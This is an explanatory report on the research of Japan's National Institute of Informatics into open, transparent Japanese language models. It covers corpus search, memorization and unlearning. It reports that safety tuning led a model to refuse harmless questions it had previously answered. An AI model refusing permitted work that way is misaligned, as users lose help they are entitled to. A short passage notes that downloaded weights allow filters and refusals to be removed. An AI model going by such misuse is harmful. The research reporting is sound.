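# The research programme of Japan's National Institute of Informatics on transparent and reliable language models

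## The case for a fully open model and the plan of research, 2023 to 2024

The National Institute of Informatics (NII) is a public research institute in Tokyo. On 1 April 2024 it opened the Research and Development Center for Large Language Models (LLMC), which runs a project for Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) on the transparency and reliability of generative AI. The center's staff build language models and publish them with their training text, code and intermediate versions. They use this material to study why a model gives the answers it does. Much of the building happens within LLM-jp, an open research community that NII started in May 2023 and that now has more than 2,800 members. Sadao Kurohashi, NII's director-general and a specialist in natural language processing (the analysis of human language by computer), founded LLM-jp and directs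 the center.

A language model estimates which word comes next in a text. Kurohashi (2025), in *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和６年度実績報告*, a yearly report to a MEXT committee, explained the older way of doing this with a sentence about an apple. Japanese puts the verb last, so a model that has read "I, an apple" must guess what the speaker did to it. It can do so by counting:

$$P(\text{ate} \mid \text{I, an apple}) = \frac{\text{number of times “I, an apple, ate” occurs}}{\text{number of times “I, an apple” occurs}}$$

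Kurohashi gave five text fragments containing this phrase. The speaker eats the apple in three, bites it in one, and dreams of punching it in one. If these were the only text, "ate" would have a probability of 3/5 and "punched" 1/5.

Counting works only for a context of a few words, because longer strings seldom occur twice. Large language models instead use a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these in small steps so that the network gets better at predicting the next word of its training corpus, the text on which it first learns. A program first splits the corpus into tokens, pieces of text that stand in for words but need not be grammatical units. LLM-jp's first model, from 2023, had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 270 billion tokens. Training takes tens of thousands of steps, and engineers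 save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, at intervals. Afterwards they usually tune the model on pairs of questions and good answers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it.

Models trained this way write fluently but sometimes make errors, which researchers call hallucinations. In the talk *大規模言語モデルにおけるハルシネーションとその対策*, LLMC researcher Tsuta (2024) distinguished two kinds. Factual errors conflict with the real world, as when a model names Charles Lindbergh as the first man on the moon or invents a history in which unicorns ran across the plains of Atlantis. Faithfulness errors conflict with what the user supplied. For example, a model given a passage that places the source of the Shinano River in Nagano might write a summary that places it in Niigata. Tsuta also counted logical mistakes as faithfulness errors, such as solving 2x = 8 and getting 3.

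### From a study group to a national center

LLM-jp began as a reaction to ChatGPT. On 14 March 2023 Japanese language researchers held an emergency panel on whether the chatbot had made their field obsolete. In his prize lecture, *LLM-jp*, Kurohashi (2024) recalled answering that the old field would end and a new one would begin, concerned with human understanding, education and the reliability of information. The new field needed a completely open language model, and Japan needed one trained on enough Japanese text. He ended by asking his colleagues to build it together.

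About 30 of them met in May. They agreed to publish everything, including their discussions and failures, and to let in anyone who accepted that rule. *LLM-jp* (2024), the community's technical paper, acknowledges that nobody in the model-building group had solid experience of training a model above 10 billion parameters. A network fault lost data passing between processors, and the group could not repair it in time, so they cut their cluster from 128 processors to 96. The training run stopped several times, and somebody had to restart it by hand. It took 26 days, when 21 would have been enough. They released the model on 20 October 2023 with its corpus and tuning data.

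In November they tried a model of 175 billion parameters on a national research computer, and in early 2024 they won computing time from the economy ministry for a full attempt. By the time NII's *Research and Development Center for Large Language Models Established at National Institute* (2024) announced the new center, LLM-jp had more than 1,000 participants. Doctors, lawyers and engineers from industry had joined the linguists and computer scientists.

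### Kurohashi's argument

Seven weeks after the opening, Kurohashi put the case for the project to MEXT's information committee. In his slides, *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成」について* (Kurohashi, 2024), he began with cost, arguing that language models had become big science. He said a single Japanese company could build a model with 10 billion parameters but would struggle with 100 billion and with adequate safety work. As a result, a few organizations controlled the field, which he called unhealthy, adding that OpenAI was no longer open.

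These organizations do not publish the corpora behind their strong models, so he concluded that the whole system is a black box and that nobody knows what makes it clever or able to handle many languages. Hallucination and bias also remain unsolved. He also noted that Japanese made up 0.11% of the data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and that such models handle Japanese less well than English. Even if foreign firms placed servers in Japan and obtained a government security certificate, economic security would remain a concern.

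These last points support a Japanese model but not an open one, since a Japanese company could meet them all by training a closed model on plenty of Japanese text and running it in Tokyo. The case for openness rests on the earlier steps, and it is too quick to conclude there that nobody can explain a model's behaviour because its data are secret. A network of 100 billion parameters is hard to understand even for someone who has every file. Kurohashi (2025) conceded as much eight months later in *オープンデータと生成AI*, an article for university computing staff, calling it difficult in principle to find the grounds of an output by following how the network produced it. It is not hard, however, to search the corpus for training text that resembles the output. A more modest and more defensible claim is that publication lets researchers compare a model's training data with its output, even though it does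 not explain how the network produced that output.

How much a developer publishes varies, and Kurohashi sorted models into three classes in May 2024:

- Closed models, such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3, which outsiders can reach only through a chat page or a programming interface.
- Open-weight models (he wrote simply "open"), such as Llama 2 and Falcon, whose final parameters anyone can download.
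- Fully open models, which come with parameters, training code, training corpus and all checkpoints.

He cited a transparency index on which GPT-4 scored 48 out of 100 and Llama 2, whose weights are free to download, scored only 54. He remarked that the only fully open models were small English ones, such as Pythia, with 12 billion parameters, and LLM360, with 7 billion. LLM-jp meant to fill that gap.

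There are now more fully open models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models with their corpus, code and checkpoints. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a multilingual model of up to 70 billion parameters, with its checkpoints and the means to rebuild its corpus. NII's *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発* records that LLM-jp's current series, LLM-jp-4, also comes with its corpus, tokenizer and training recipes.

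### What each kind of access allows

Whether reliability research needs all of this depends on the question. The table lists some typical questions and the minimum access an outsider needs to study each one properly.

| Question | Least access | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Does an answer conflict with the facts, or with the text supplied? | Interface | Checks it against a reference work or the supplied text |
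| Does the model waver on a question? | Interface | Asks it many times and compares the answers |
| How probable did the network make each token it wrote? | Weights (some interfaces return part of this) | Reads off the probabilities |
| Which language do the middle layers work in? | Weights | Reads off the words those layers would predict if they were the last (the logit lens) |
| When in training did an ability appear? | Checkpoints | Runs one test on every saved copy |
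| Did a false statement stand in the training text? | Corpus | Searches for it |
| How much of its training text can the model repeat? | Corpus | Compares output with the original passages |
| Which text brought about a change in the model? | Checkpoints and corpus, in training order | Looks at what the model read between two saved copies |
| Would the model behave differently without certain data? | Corpus and training code | Removes the data and trains again |

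Detecting hallucinations is at the top of the table. Tsuta described two kinds of detection method and found that checking an answer against outside sources was more accurate, while estimating the model's uncertainty was faster. Neither needs the training corpus, so the argument for openness is weak for detection. It is strong for research on causes, such as explaining where a hallucination came from, which is further down the table along with any claim about how learning proceeds.

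Some of the programme's own studies needed only model weights, while others needed more. *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告* (Kurohashi, 2026) lists two studies of how models handle Japanese and English. One team applied the logit lens to finished models, which requires only their weights. The other compared 16 checkpoints of models in five sizes, which would have been impossible with an ordinary open-weight release.

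### Objections

Developers of closed models publish some of their research on how their models work. In 2025, Kurohashi cited a study by Anthropic, the American maker of the closed model Claude, as an example of progress on the principles behind language models. Such firms also give selected outside reviewers access. The claim that "nobody knows" was always an overstatement, because the firms' own researchers have access to every file and a far stronger model to examine.

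Rio Yokota, who helps lead model building at LLMC, complained in *競争より協創* (2024), an issue of the institute's magazine NII Today, that outsiders cannot repeat the large firms' work. The firms keep their know-how to themselves, he said, so users have no remedy when a problem appears. Kurohashi lists poor reproducibility among the faults of closed models, along with the price of subscriptions and the difficulty of processing confidential data. Poor reproducibility is the fault that matters for science, and an outside reviewer only partly helps with it because the developer chooses the reviewer and the terms.

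An open-weight model would fix most of those faults, and it already allows a good deal of analysis, as the upper half of the table shows. The programme's case for going further rests on access to the model's data and training history. Jun Suzuki, the other leader of model building, told NII Today that hardly any model in the world came with its data, its checkpoints and the order in which the data was used in training. He thought researchers everywhere might therefore adopt LLMC's as a standard model to study. His argument seems right for anyone asking how a behaviour arose, but weights are enough for someone who only wants to test or adjust it.

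A harder problem is that fully open models are weaker than the best closed ones, and findings from them may not carry over. Suzuki himself gave evidence for this. During training, the measured error sometimes jumps (a "loss spike"), occasionally so badly that it is better to start again. These spikes become more common as models grow, and some problems appear only in large models. LLMC concluded that it had to build a large model, and in December 2024 it released a fully open one with 172 billion parameters, about the estimated size of GPT-3.5, which was by then more than two years old. Suzuki said that LLMC was not trying to make the world's best model. He compared its work to public works, which would raise the basic standard for everyone in Japan.

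Kurohashi noted that many of the failings people found in ChatGPT in 2023 had gone by January 2025, once models could search documents, write programs and reason at length. We may therefore learn little about a newer model from an error rate measured on an older one. A finding about the order in which a network learns things is more likely to apply to other models, though researchers still have to check that it does.

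Other people wrote most of the corpus, which raises questions of copyright. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets developers train on protected works without permission. A model's output can still infringe if it resembles a work and depends on it, and authors' groups have protested. Kurohashi thinks developers should use whatever is already open on the web, including the free part of paywalled articles, often a third to a half of the text. His main proposal is to show users, beside each answer, the training texts most similar to it, with links. Readers would follow the links and some would pay, so supplying text for training would serve as advertising.

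That may satisfy a newspaper, if readers do click. It does not cover releasing the collected texts to the public, which full openness adds, and it does not help a private person whose telephone number is in the corpus. *LLM-jp* reports that, of 1,867 Japanese web texts labelled for harmful content, 26 were marked as exposing personal information and 84 as exposing companies' information. The researchers had chosen texts that were likely to be harmful, so the figures can't be used to estimate a rate for the web at large. They had not yet used the labels to clean the corpora of their first two models. In July 2026 Kurohashi still listed an opt-out system and incentives for rights holders as goals for the end of the project.

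LLM-jp is completely open, but Kurohashi said in June 2024 that some of LLMC's work on data and with companies might be closed. He also hopes to train on digitized books from the National Diet Library and programmes from the public broadcaster NHK. Their owners could well allow training but refuse publication, which may increase the pressure to keep some work closed.

Misuse gets less attention from the programme than it deserves. Kurohashi himself compared generative AI to a handgun, which people would not want sold without a licence, and named hacking and weapons of mass destruction among the dangers. The safeguards he described are tuning a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter and tune away the refusals. This problem applies equally to open-weight models, and the danger is probably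 small with models as capable as LLM-jp's, but it would grow if a fully open model caught up with the closed ones.

### The plan to March 2029

MEXT planned the project to run until March 2029, the end of Japan's fiscal year 2028. In *生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発* (2023), it requested 2,987 million yen for the first full year; the Cabinet Office lists 690 million in the budget for that year. MEXT also records a larger supplementary budget of 4,242 million yen for fiscal 2023, most of which went to computing. The ministry chose to judge the project by the number of papers, participating institutions, requests for advice from companies, tokens of Japanese text and parameters, none of which measures whether anyone has made a model more reliable or explained one better.

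Kurohashi divided the work into three areas and twelve numbered tasks. The first area, construction, covers gathering and filtering text (task 1), preparing the computers (2) and training the models (3). The second covers transparency, reliability and acceptance by society (4 to 10). The third, technical improvement, covers adapting models to specialised fields and making lighter ones (11), and work on the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models (12). In mid-2024 he had 15 researchers, several working on more than one task.

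**Task 4** covers a search tool for the training corpus and tools for observing a model's inputs and outputs. *LLM-jp* proposes using the search tool to trace a model's output back to its training text, partly to look for the causes of hallucination.

**Task 5** is to study what tuning does to a model. LLM-jp had already seen a large effect in its first model, which it tuned partly on old examination-style data for language software, with short, fixed answers. One version scored 0.536 on a benchmark made from the same kind of data, but on open questions judged by GPT-4 it beat an older OpenAI model only 6.9% of the time. A later version tuned without the examination data fell to 0.365 on the benchmark and rose to 60.0% on the open questions. *LLM-jp* attributes much of the gain to dropping that data, but the team had also added better instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect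 of either change.

**Task 6** covers safety measures in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, the rules on AI that the G7 countries began to draft in 2023. Here the first tool was AnswerCarefully, a set of 945 awkward or dangerous questions with model answers, which people wrote in Japanese from scratch. The team tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on 762 of them and had three people grade its replies to 61 others:

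| Tuning | Replies that broke safety rules | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Without AnswerCarefully | 68.9% | 9.8% |
| With AnswerCarefully | 52.5% | 29.5% |
| With 16 copies of AnswerCarefully | 47.5% | 29.5% |

The data helped on a small test, but nearly half the replies still broke the rules. Satoshi Sekine, who leads the safety group, told NII Today that after tuning on about 200 such items, a model also began to refuse harmless questions it had answered before.

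**Task 7** aims to limit the influence of altered or biased data. One existing way to measure bias was a Japanese version of an English test for social prejudice, with 50,856 multiple-choice questions on age, disability, gender identity, appearance and sexual orientation. The Japanese version leaves out four of the original categories, including race and religion, because American and Japanese society differ too much in those areas.

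Task 8 is the prevention of hallucination, partly by giving the model outside documents to answer from. Yusuke Miyao, who works on tuning and evaluation, doubted that anyone could eliminate hallucination within the model itself. He explained in NII Today that a language model is meant to produce sequences of words it has not seen, and that inside the model, an invention in a story is no different from a false statement of fact. We can distinguish the two only by comparing them with the world. If he is right, a corpus search alone cannot establish whether an answer is true, because even if it finds the answer's source, that source may be wrong.

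**Task 9** is to build and run a platform for monitoring language models. **Task 10** covers legal and ethical evaluation and involved Ken Satoh, head of a center for AI and law. Yoshiaki Nishigai, a legal scholar at that center, gave an example of the difficulty. A developer might train a model never to write anything that lowers a person's reputation, but Japanese law allows such statements when they are true and serve the public interest, and also allows fair comment. The model would then avoid more than the law requires, and teaching it to judge the exceptions would be very hard.

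As the technology advanced, Kurohashi expanded the plan in April 2025 to include models that handle images as well as text, and a test model of 670 billion to a trillion parameters. The largest model in training in July 2026 was in the 300-billion-parameter class. His 2026 report lists six goals for March 2029: an understanding of how models work, a lawful and lasting supply of data, published training methods, a center for AI safety, cooperation with other countries that want their own models, and reliable AI for schools, hospitals and public offices.

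## Tracing a model's output back to its training text, 2024

A researcher who has a model's training corpus can look there for the origin of something the model wrote. In 2024, researchers at LLMC and elsewhere worked on three ways to do this. The first is to search the corpus for passages that resemble the output. The second is to give the model the start of a training passage and check whether it reproduces the rest. The third is to make a trained model forget a whole dataset, then measure what else it gets worse at.

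### Searching the corpus

*LLM-jp* describes two kinds of search that the community was trying out. One, sparse search, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, usually giving rare words more weight. It works well when the output contains a distinctive name or phrase, or text that the model has copied. But it misses paraphrases. A search for "the physician prescribed rest" would rank "her doctor told her to stay in bed" very low.

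Dense search finds texts by meaning. A separate neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It can find paraphrases and, with a multilingual network, match a Japanese answer to an English source. This is useful for LLM-jp, whose first model was trained on about as much English as Japanese. However, embeddings blur details. If one passage places a river's source in Nagano and another places it in Niigata, their embeddings may be almost the same, though that difference may be the error a researcher is trying to trace.

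Kurohashi demonstrated a search to MEXT's information committee in May 2024, using the old Japanese belief that catfish cause or foretell earthquakes as an example. The program searched 260 billion tokens and gave the dataset, web address and training step of each passage it found. The top result, from the Japanese Wikipedia article on earthquakes, describes a giant catfish that lives deep underground and shakes the earth by thrashing about, and adds that nobody has found evidence that catfish can predict earthquakes. The model was trained on this passage at step 28,955 of 61,000. The next result, a Geological Survey of Japan page used at step 168, mentions a saying that catfish thrash before an earthquake.

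These results show that the model was trained on text about the catfish, but not that its output depended on either passage. The belief is well known in Japan, so the corpus probably contains many more pages about it, and the model might have written the same thing without these two passages.

Daisuke Kawahara of Waseda University, who works on LLM-jp's corpus, listed two uses for the tool in September 2024 besides studying hallucination. Users could judge whether to trust an answer, and developers could give credit when an output closely resembles a copyrighted work. He pointed out that none of this is possible with GPT-4 or an open-weight model such as Llama 3.

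However, some of LLM-jp's own corpus is less open than the rest. The builders sort text into classes and distribute class L1 freely. The search tool may display L2 text, but nobody may redistribute it. L3 text is for training only, and the tool may show a description of the source but not the passage itself. In November 2025 Kawahara put about 300,000 scanned government publications from the National Diet Library in L3. Adding such material may well improve the model, but it makes the search less informative.

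Newer tools are meant to combine the strengths of both kinds of search. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps the order of the words in a query but allows similar words, insertions and omissions. The program searches more than a trillion words in about a tenth of a second, and an online version covers LLM-jp's third corpus. The fact-checking system described in *LLM-jp FactCheck* (Kiyomaru, Deguchi and colleagues, 2026) still searches by word overlap.

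### What a model can repeat

The link between output and corpus is much stronger when a model reproduces a long passage. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Kiyomaru, Sugiura and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in two fully open families: Pythia, with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, and LLM-jp's first models, with 1.3 and 13 billion. For each family, the researchers drew about 30,000 passages of 50 tokens at random from the training corpus. They prompted the model with the 50, 150, 450 or 950 tokens that preceded each passage and had it write the next 50, always choosing the most probable token.

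A passage counted as exactly memorized if all 50 tokens matched, and as approximately memorized if the output's BLEU score was above 0.75. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, usually combines the shares of single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four in the output that also occur in the original. If the model gets one token wrong in the middle of the passage, the four shares are 49/50, 47/49, 45/48 and 43/47, and their geometric mean is about 0.95. Four wrong tokens, spaced well apart, give about 0.79 and still pass, while five give about 0.73 and fail.

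Larger models repeated more of their training text, as did models given longer prompts. Models reproduced passages that appeared in 11 to 100 documents far more often than those that appeared in 10 or fewer. Under the most favourable conditions, Pythia's rate reached about 40% for exact memorization and 60% for approximate memorization. Kawahara reported the same 60% peak for LLM-jp's 13-billion-parameter model. These rates are for repeated text with favourable prompts and timing, so they are a poor estimate of how much of its whole corpus a model can recite.

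Kiyomaru and colleagues also used the order of the training data to find the last step at which the model had read each passage. Models were less likely to repeat text that had not appeared late in training, even if it was common in the corpus. Kawahara described this as forgetting, which is plausible, but the comparison does not fully separate timing from repetition. If copies are scattered at random, a passage with more copies is more likely to have one near the end. Among passages with 11 to 100 copies, those last seen late would therefore tend to have more copies. Few passages in this group would be last seen early, since even one with only 11 copies would have them all in the first half of training about once in 2,000 cases.

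### Did the model learn it from one reading?

The model reproduced some passages almost word for word although their exact wording occurred only once in the corpus. One of the researchers read these passages and found that most had many near-duplicates, such as program code with different variable names or advertisements that changed only the name of the town, so the model had in effect been trained on the text many times.

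To count such relatives, the team used the weighted Jaccard similarity:

$$J_W(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i \min(a_i,b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i,b_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the numbers of times token $i$ occurs in the two passages. Take two invented advertisements, "two rooms near Ueno station and near shops" and "two rooms near Kobe station and near parks", and treat each word as a token:

| Tokens | Count in Ueno text | Count in Kobe text | Sum of smaller counts | Sum of larger counts |
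|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| two, rooms, station, and | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| near | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ueno, shops | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kobe, parks | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

The similarity is 6/10, or 0.6, which just meets the team's threshold for near-duplicates. They chose this threshold by looking at examples. Two passages of 50 tokens must share at least 38 tokens to meet it.

The formula ignores word order, and applying it to every stretch of a corpus would take far too long. The program therefore first stored every run of ten tokens in a passage and calculated the similarity only where a document contained one of those runs. Processing each corpus still took about a day and a half on machines with 640 processors in total.

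Once the team set aside passages with near-duplicates, the models rarely seemed to have memorized anything. One researcher examined 20 of the remaining cases from each of the larger models, all with 950-token prompts, and judged how the model had probably managed them:

| Probable explanation | Pythia 12B | LLM-jp 13B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copied from the prompt | 55% | 60% |
| Continued a regular pattern | 45% | 40% |
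| Memorized text that had near-duplicates after all | 0% | 20% |
| Memorized a unique text | 0% | 0% |

The LLM-jp column adds up to more than 100% because a case could have several explanations. In one Pythia example, the prompt contained the full text of an online comment about a "right-winger" quoting a Trotskyist, followed by the start of the same comment, so the model only had to copy it. An LLM-jp prompt listed the volumes of a comic up to the start of an entry for volume 6, and the model continued with volumes 7 and 8. The program had also missed some advertisements that shared a template, because very long place names reduced the overlap.

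None of the 40 cases was memorized from a single reading, but with only 20 cases per model, the true share of such cases that are memorized could be as high as about 14%. The result is somewhat reassuring for people whose writing appears only once in a corpus. It is less reassuring for someone whose telephone number appears only once, because a number is much shorter than 50 tokens and a model could reveal one without passing either test.

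Anyone can spot copying from a prompt by reading the prompt. The team needed the corpus to find out which passages were unique, and the training order to find out when the model was last trained on each one. The narrower question of whether a model can reproduce a particular text requires only its weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports tests of whether models would produce 50-token passages from particular books, including models whose developers had not disclosed whether they used the book collection in question. The amount the models reproduced varied widely by book and model. This approach works for someone who already has a suspect text, but it cannot show how many copies of that text the model was trained on.

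Larger models memorize more, so the findings may not hold for them. Kiyomaru and colleagues planned to repeat the study on LLM-jp's 172-billion-parameter model. In November 2025, Kawahara still listed memorization and forgetting as current work.

### Japanese newspaper text

Developers often make a Japanese model by training a foreign one further. In *Quantifying Memorization in Continual Pre-training with Japanese General or Industry-Specific Corpora*, Takahashi and Ishihara (2025) measured how much such a model memorizes from the added text. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on either Japanese Wikipedia or articles from the financial newspaper Nikkei, where Ishihara works. Ishihara presented research on memorized news text to LLM-jp's study group in August 2025.

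Takahashi and Ishihara gave the model up to 200 characters from the start of an article and counted how many characters of its continuation matched the original before the first mistake. With Nikkei articles, the longest match rose from 15 to 27 characters during training. The average rose from about 1.0 to 1.5 within the first 1,000 steps, compared with a rise from 1.34 to 1.53 for Wikipedia. The researchers concluded that specialised text carries a greater risk. The average did rise more for Nikkei, but both averages ended at only about 1.5 characters.

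Some of what they counted as memorization may also be pattern learning of the kind that Kiyomaru and colleagues found. In one example, the model had to continue a report on German government bonds. After 1,000 steps it reproduced Nikkei's standard phrasing almost perfectly, but it gave a yield of 0.335% where the article had minus 0.179%. It seems to have learned how Nikkei writes such reports but not the contents of this one.

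In a separate test, Takahashi and Ishihara tried to tell from the model's token probabilities whether it had trained on an article. Their best result was 0.689 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The unseen Nikkei articles all came from 2023 and the training articles from 2010 to 2022, so the unseen ones may have been less predictable to the model partly because they covered newer events. A method that uses only the least probable tokens, which had done well in English, did worse than averaging over the whole text. They suggest that the lack of spaces between Japanese words may be one reason.

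Takahashi and Ishihara's choice of Llama 3 also limited what they could learn. The model continued Wikipedia articles fairly well before any extra training, probably because its original training data included them, but Meta does not publish that data. Takahashi and Ishihara noted that a model with a known corpus would allow more detailed analysis.

### Estimating influence by unlearning

A dataset can affect a model without the model repeating any of it. Training a second model without the dataset and comparing the two measures this effect directly, but doing so for every dataset takes too much computation. In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) proposed UnTrac, which estimates the effect with less computation. Isonuma now works at LLMC, but did this research at the universities of Edinburgh and Tokyo.

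Training lowers a model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text it should predict. Unlearning does the opposite. At each step, the program adjusts the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ on a batch $z_i$ from the dataset:

$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}+\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta_{i-1})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction of steepest increase, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After $T$ steps, the researcher measures how far the loss has risen on a test set $Z'$, such as a collection of toxic sentences:

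$$\text{influence}=L(Z',\theta_T)-L(Z',\theta_0)$$

If unlearning a set of web pages makes toxic sentences much less probable, the web pages probably helped the model to learn them.

UnTrac needs a separate run for every training dataset. A variant, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test set once and measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset. This works because a small unlearning step on text $z$ changes the loss on another text $z'$ by roughly $\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$, which is the same if the two texts are swapped. The approximation gets worse with more steps, so UnTrac-Inv should use few steps and large batches.

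Isonuma and Titov first tried both methods on a model of 3 billion parameters that they had trained on four simple tasks. The test was to name the number after a given one, in digits. They wanted to know whether unlearning would confuse tasks that merely shared an answer format. The figures below show relative influence, and each column has its own scale:

| Training task | Retraining without it | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv |
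|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Next number, in digits | 1.263 | 1.443 | 0.980 |
| Next number, in words | 0.692 | 0.344 | 1.014 |
| Length of a word, in digits | −1.064 | −0.574 | −1.104 |
| Length of a word, in words | −0.891 | −1.212 | −0.891 |

Both methods put the two related tasks above the unrelated ones, whatever the format.

In the harder test, the researchers trained OPT-125M, a small model with 125 million parameters, on eight datasets of books, news, web pages and Wikipedia. They then retrained it without each dataset in turn to measure that dataset's true influence on toxic language (ToxiGen), gender bias (WinoBias) and false answers (TruthfulQA). The table gives the correlation between estimated and true influence, where 1 is perfect agreement. TracIn is an older method that compares gradients at several checkpoints.

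| Test set | Dataset sizes | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv | TracIn |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ToxiGen | Equal | 0.419 | 0.372 | 0.207 |
| WinoBias | Equal | 0.743 | 0.813 | 0.082 |
| TruthfulQA | Equal | 0.314 | 0.582 | 0.591 |
| ToxiGen | Different | 0.403 | 0.393 | −0.187 |
| WinoBias | Different | 0.518 | 0.275 | 0.183 |
| TruthfulQA | Different | 0.246 | 0.360 | 0.081 |

The new methods did better overall, but many of the correlations are modest, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation. Isonuma and Titov also chose their settings by looking at results on ToxiGen, which probably inflates the scores there. The choice of update rule had a large effect. UnTrac's correlation on ToxiGen was −0.147 with the plain rule above and 0.419 with Adam, a common method that adapts the step size for each parameter. Two similar methods gave 0.418 and 0.345. With eight datasets, a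 single correlation could not be statistically significant, so Isonuma and Titov split each test set into parts and averaged the results. They did not claim that the methods were ready for practical use, and called for more checks against retraining.

UnTrac took about four hours per dataset on one processor, and UnTrac-Inv took about 30 minutes per test set, not counting evaluation. Neither needs intermediate checkpoints, so both can be run with the final weights and the training data. Unlearning one text also affects similar texts, so UnTrac would give a score even for a dataset the model was never trained on. Only a published corpus lets researchers check whether the dataset was used in training, and therefore whether the score could reflect its influence.

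In *LLMの学習メカニズムの解明*, a 2025 talk on how language models learn, Isonuma demonstrated unlearning on an LLM-jp model with 1.8 billion parameters. When asked where NII was, the model first correctly answered Hitotsubashi, in central Tokyo. After one round of unlearning, it placed NII on the grounds of a polar research institute in Tachikawa, in western Tokyo. After ten rounds, it answered only "Fuchu, Tokyo". This points to a weakness in the method, since a model that has unlearned a fact may simply avoid the right answer instead of behaving like a model that never learned it.

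Isonuma also returned to the OPT-125M experiment. Web pages had contributed heavily to toxic output and Wikipedia little, as one would expect, but books described in the talk as "classic" had surprisingly also contributed heavily. Training without the web pages or the books reduced toxic output. The influential book collection in the 2024 paper is BookCorpus, which consists largely of recent self-published fiction, so "classic" may be the wrong word.

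Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) cites both the 2024 paper and a study that used unlearning to trace the training data of music generators. By November 2025, Yohei Oseki had listed unlearning among the themes of LLMC's group on the principles of language models, which he heads with Isonuma as a deputy. The group's newer work on unlearning has a different purpose. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a way to remove harmful behaviour while keeping a model's ability in a chosen field. Isonuma planned to find out which data matter at each phase of training, as a model learns first to write fluently, then to recall specialist knowledge and to reason.

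## Following a model through its training, late 2024 to 2025

Oseki's group at LLMC, the Principle Elucidation working group, existed by April 2025. In a talk that November, Oseki gave two reasons for setting it up. Explaining how language models work was part of the center's mission but seemed to get less attention than building them, and the tuning and evaluation group, which had been responsible for this analysis, already had two large jobs.

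The working group studies principles of operation, meaning how a trained model turns input into output, and principles of learning. The latter cover how a model acquires its abilities in initial training, how later tuning changes them and how unlearning removes them. To study operation, the group's members use sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Researchers can also study learning by applying such tools to successive checkpoints.

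### Which checkpoints exist, and which are public

LLMC trained eight LLM-jp-3 models of different sizes on the same corpus. Nishida, Oda and colleagues (2025), in *日本語大規模言語モデルの事前訓練過程における下流タスク性能の網羅的な分析*, a study of test scores during training, listed the checkpoints it saved:

| Parameters | Training steps | Tokens per step | Checkpoints saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 150M, 440M, 980M, 1.8B | 988,240 | 2.1 million | 1,017 each |
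| 3.7B, 7.2B, 13B | 494,120 | 4.2 million | 523 each |
| 172B | 292,812 | 7.1 million | 373 |

For all but the largest model, the engineers saved a copy at every step up to 10, every tenth step up to 100, every hundredth up to 1,000 and every thousandth after that. They also kept the training text in the form and order the model received it. Suzuki said in September 2024 that this would let any organization check a training run afterwards.

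LLMC did not immediately publish all the checkpoints it saved. In March 2025, according to Nishida and colleagues, it had released the final versions of only four of the eight models, along with some part-trained versions of the largest. A paper from the same year said that the intermediate checkpoints of the 1.8-billion-parameter model "are (or will be)" public. So for a time, only people with access to LLMC's own storage could follow most of these models through training.

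NII's *LLM-jp-3 172B Released* states that users need approval to download the untuned version of the 172-billion-parameter model and may not redistribute it or use it for certain purposes. LLMC had called the model open, and Yusuke Oda, a researcher there, later acknowledged that the licence drew criticism. In fiscal 2025 the center adopted a policy of releasing its models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

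### The failed run of LLM-jp-3 172B

LLMC had to train its largest model twice. The first run, which began in April 2024, used a bad setting in its optimizer, AdamW, a variant of the Adam update rule. Leaving out a term that slightly shrinks the parameters, AdamW updates each parameter $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the parameter's gradient, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of the gradient's square, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Dividing one average by the root of the other makes the step about the same size whether the gradients are large or small. The constant $\varepsilon$ is there only to prevent division by zero, so it should be much smaller than a typical gradient. If it is larger, it dominates the denominator and the step shrinks. For a parameter whose gradient stays constant,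 the step sizes would be:

| Gradient | Step with $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ | Step with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $10^{-3}$ | 1.00 η | 0.99 η |
| $10^{-5}$ | 1.00 η | 0.50 η |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.99 η | 0.09 η |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.91 η | 0.01 η |

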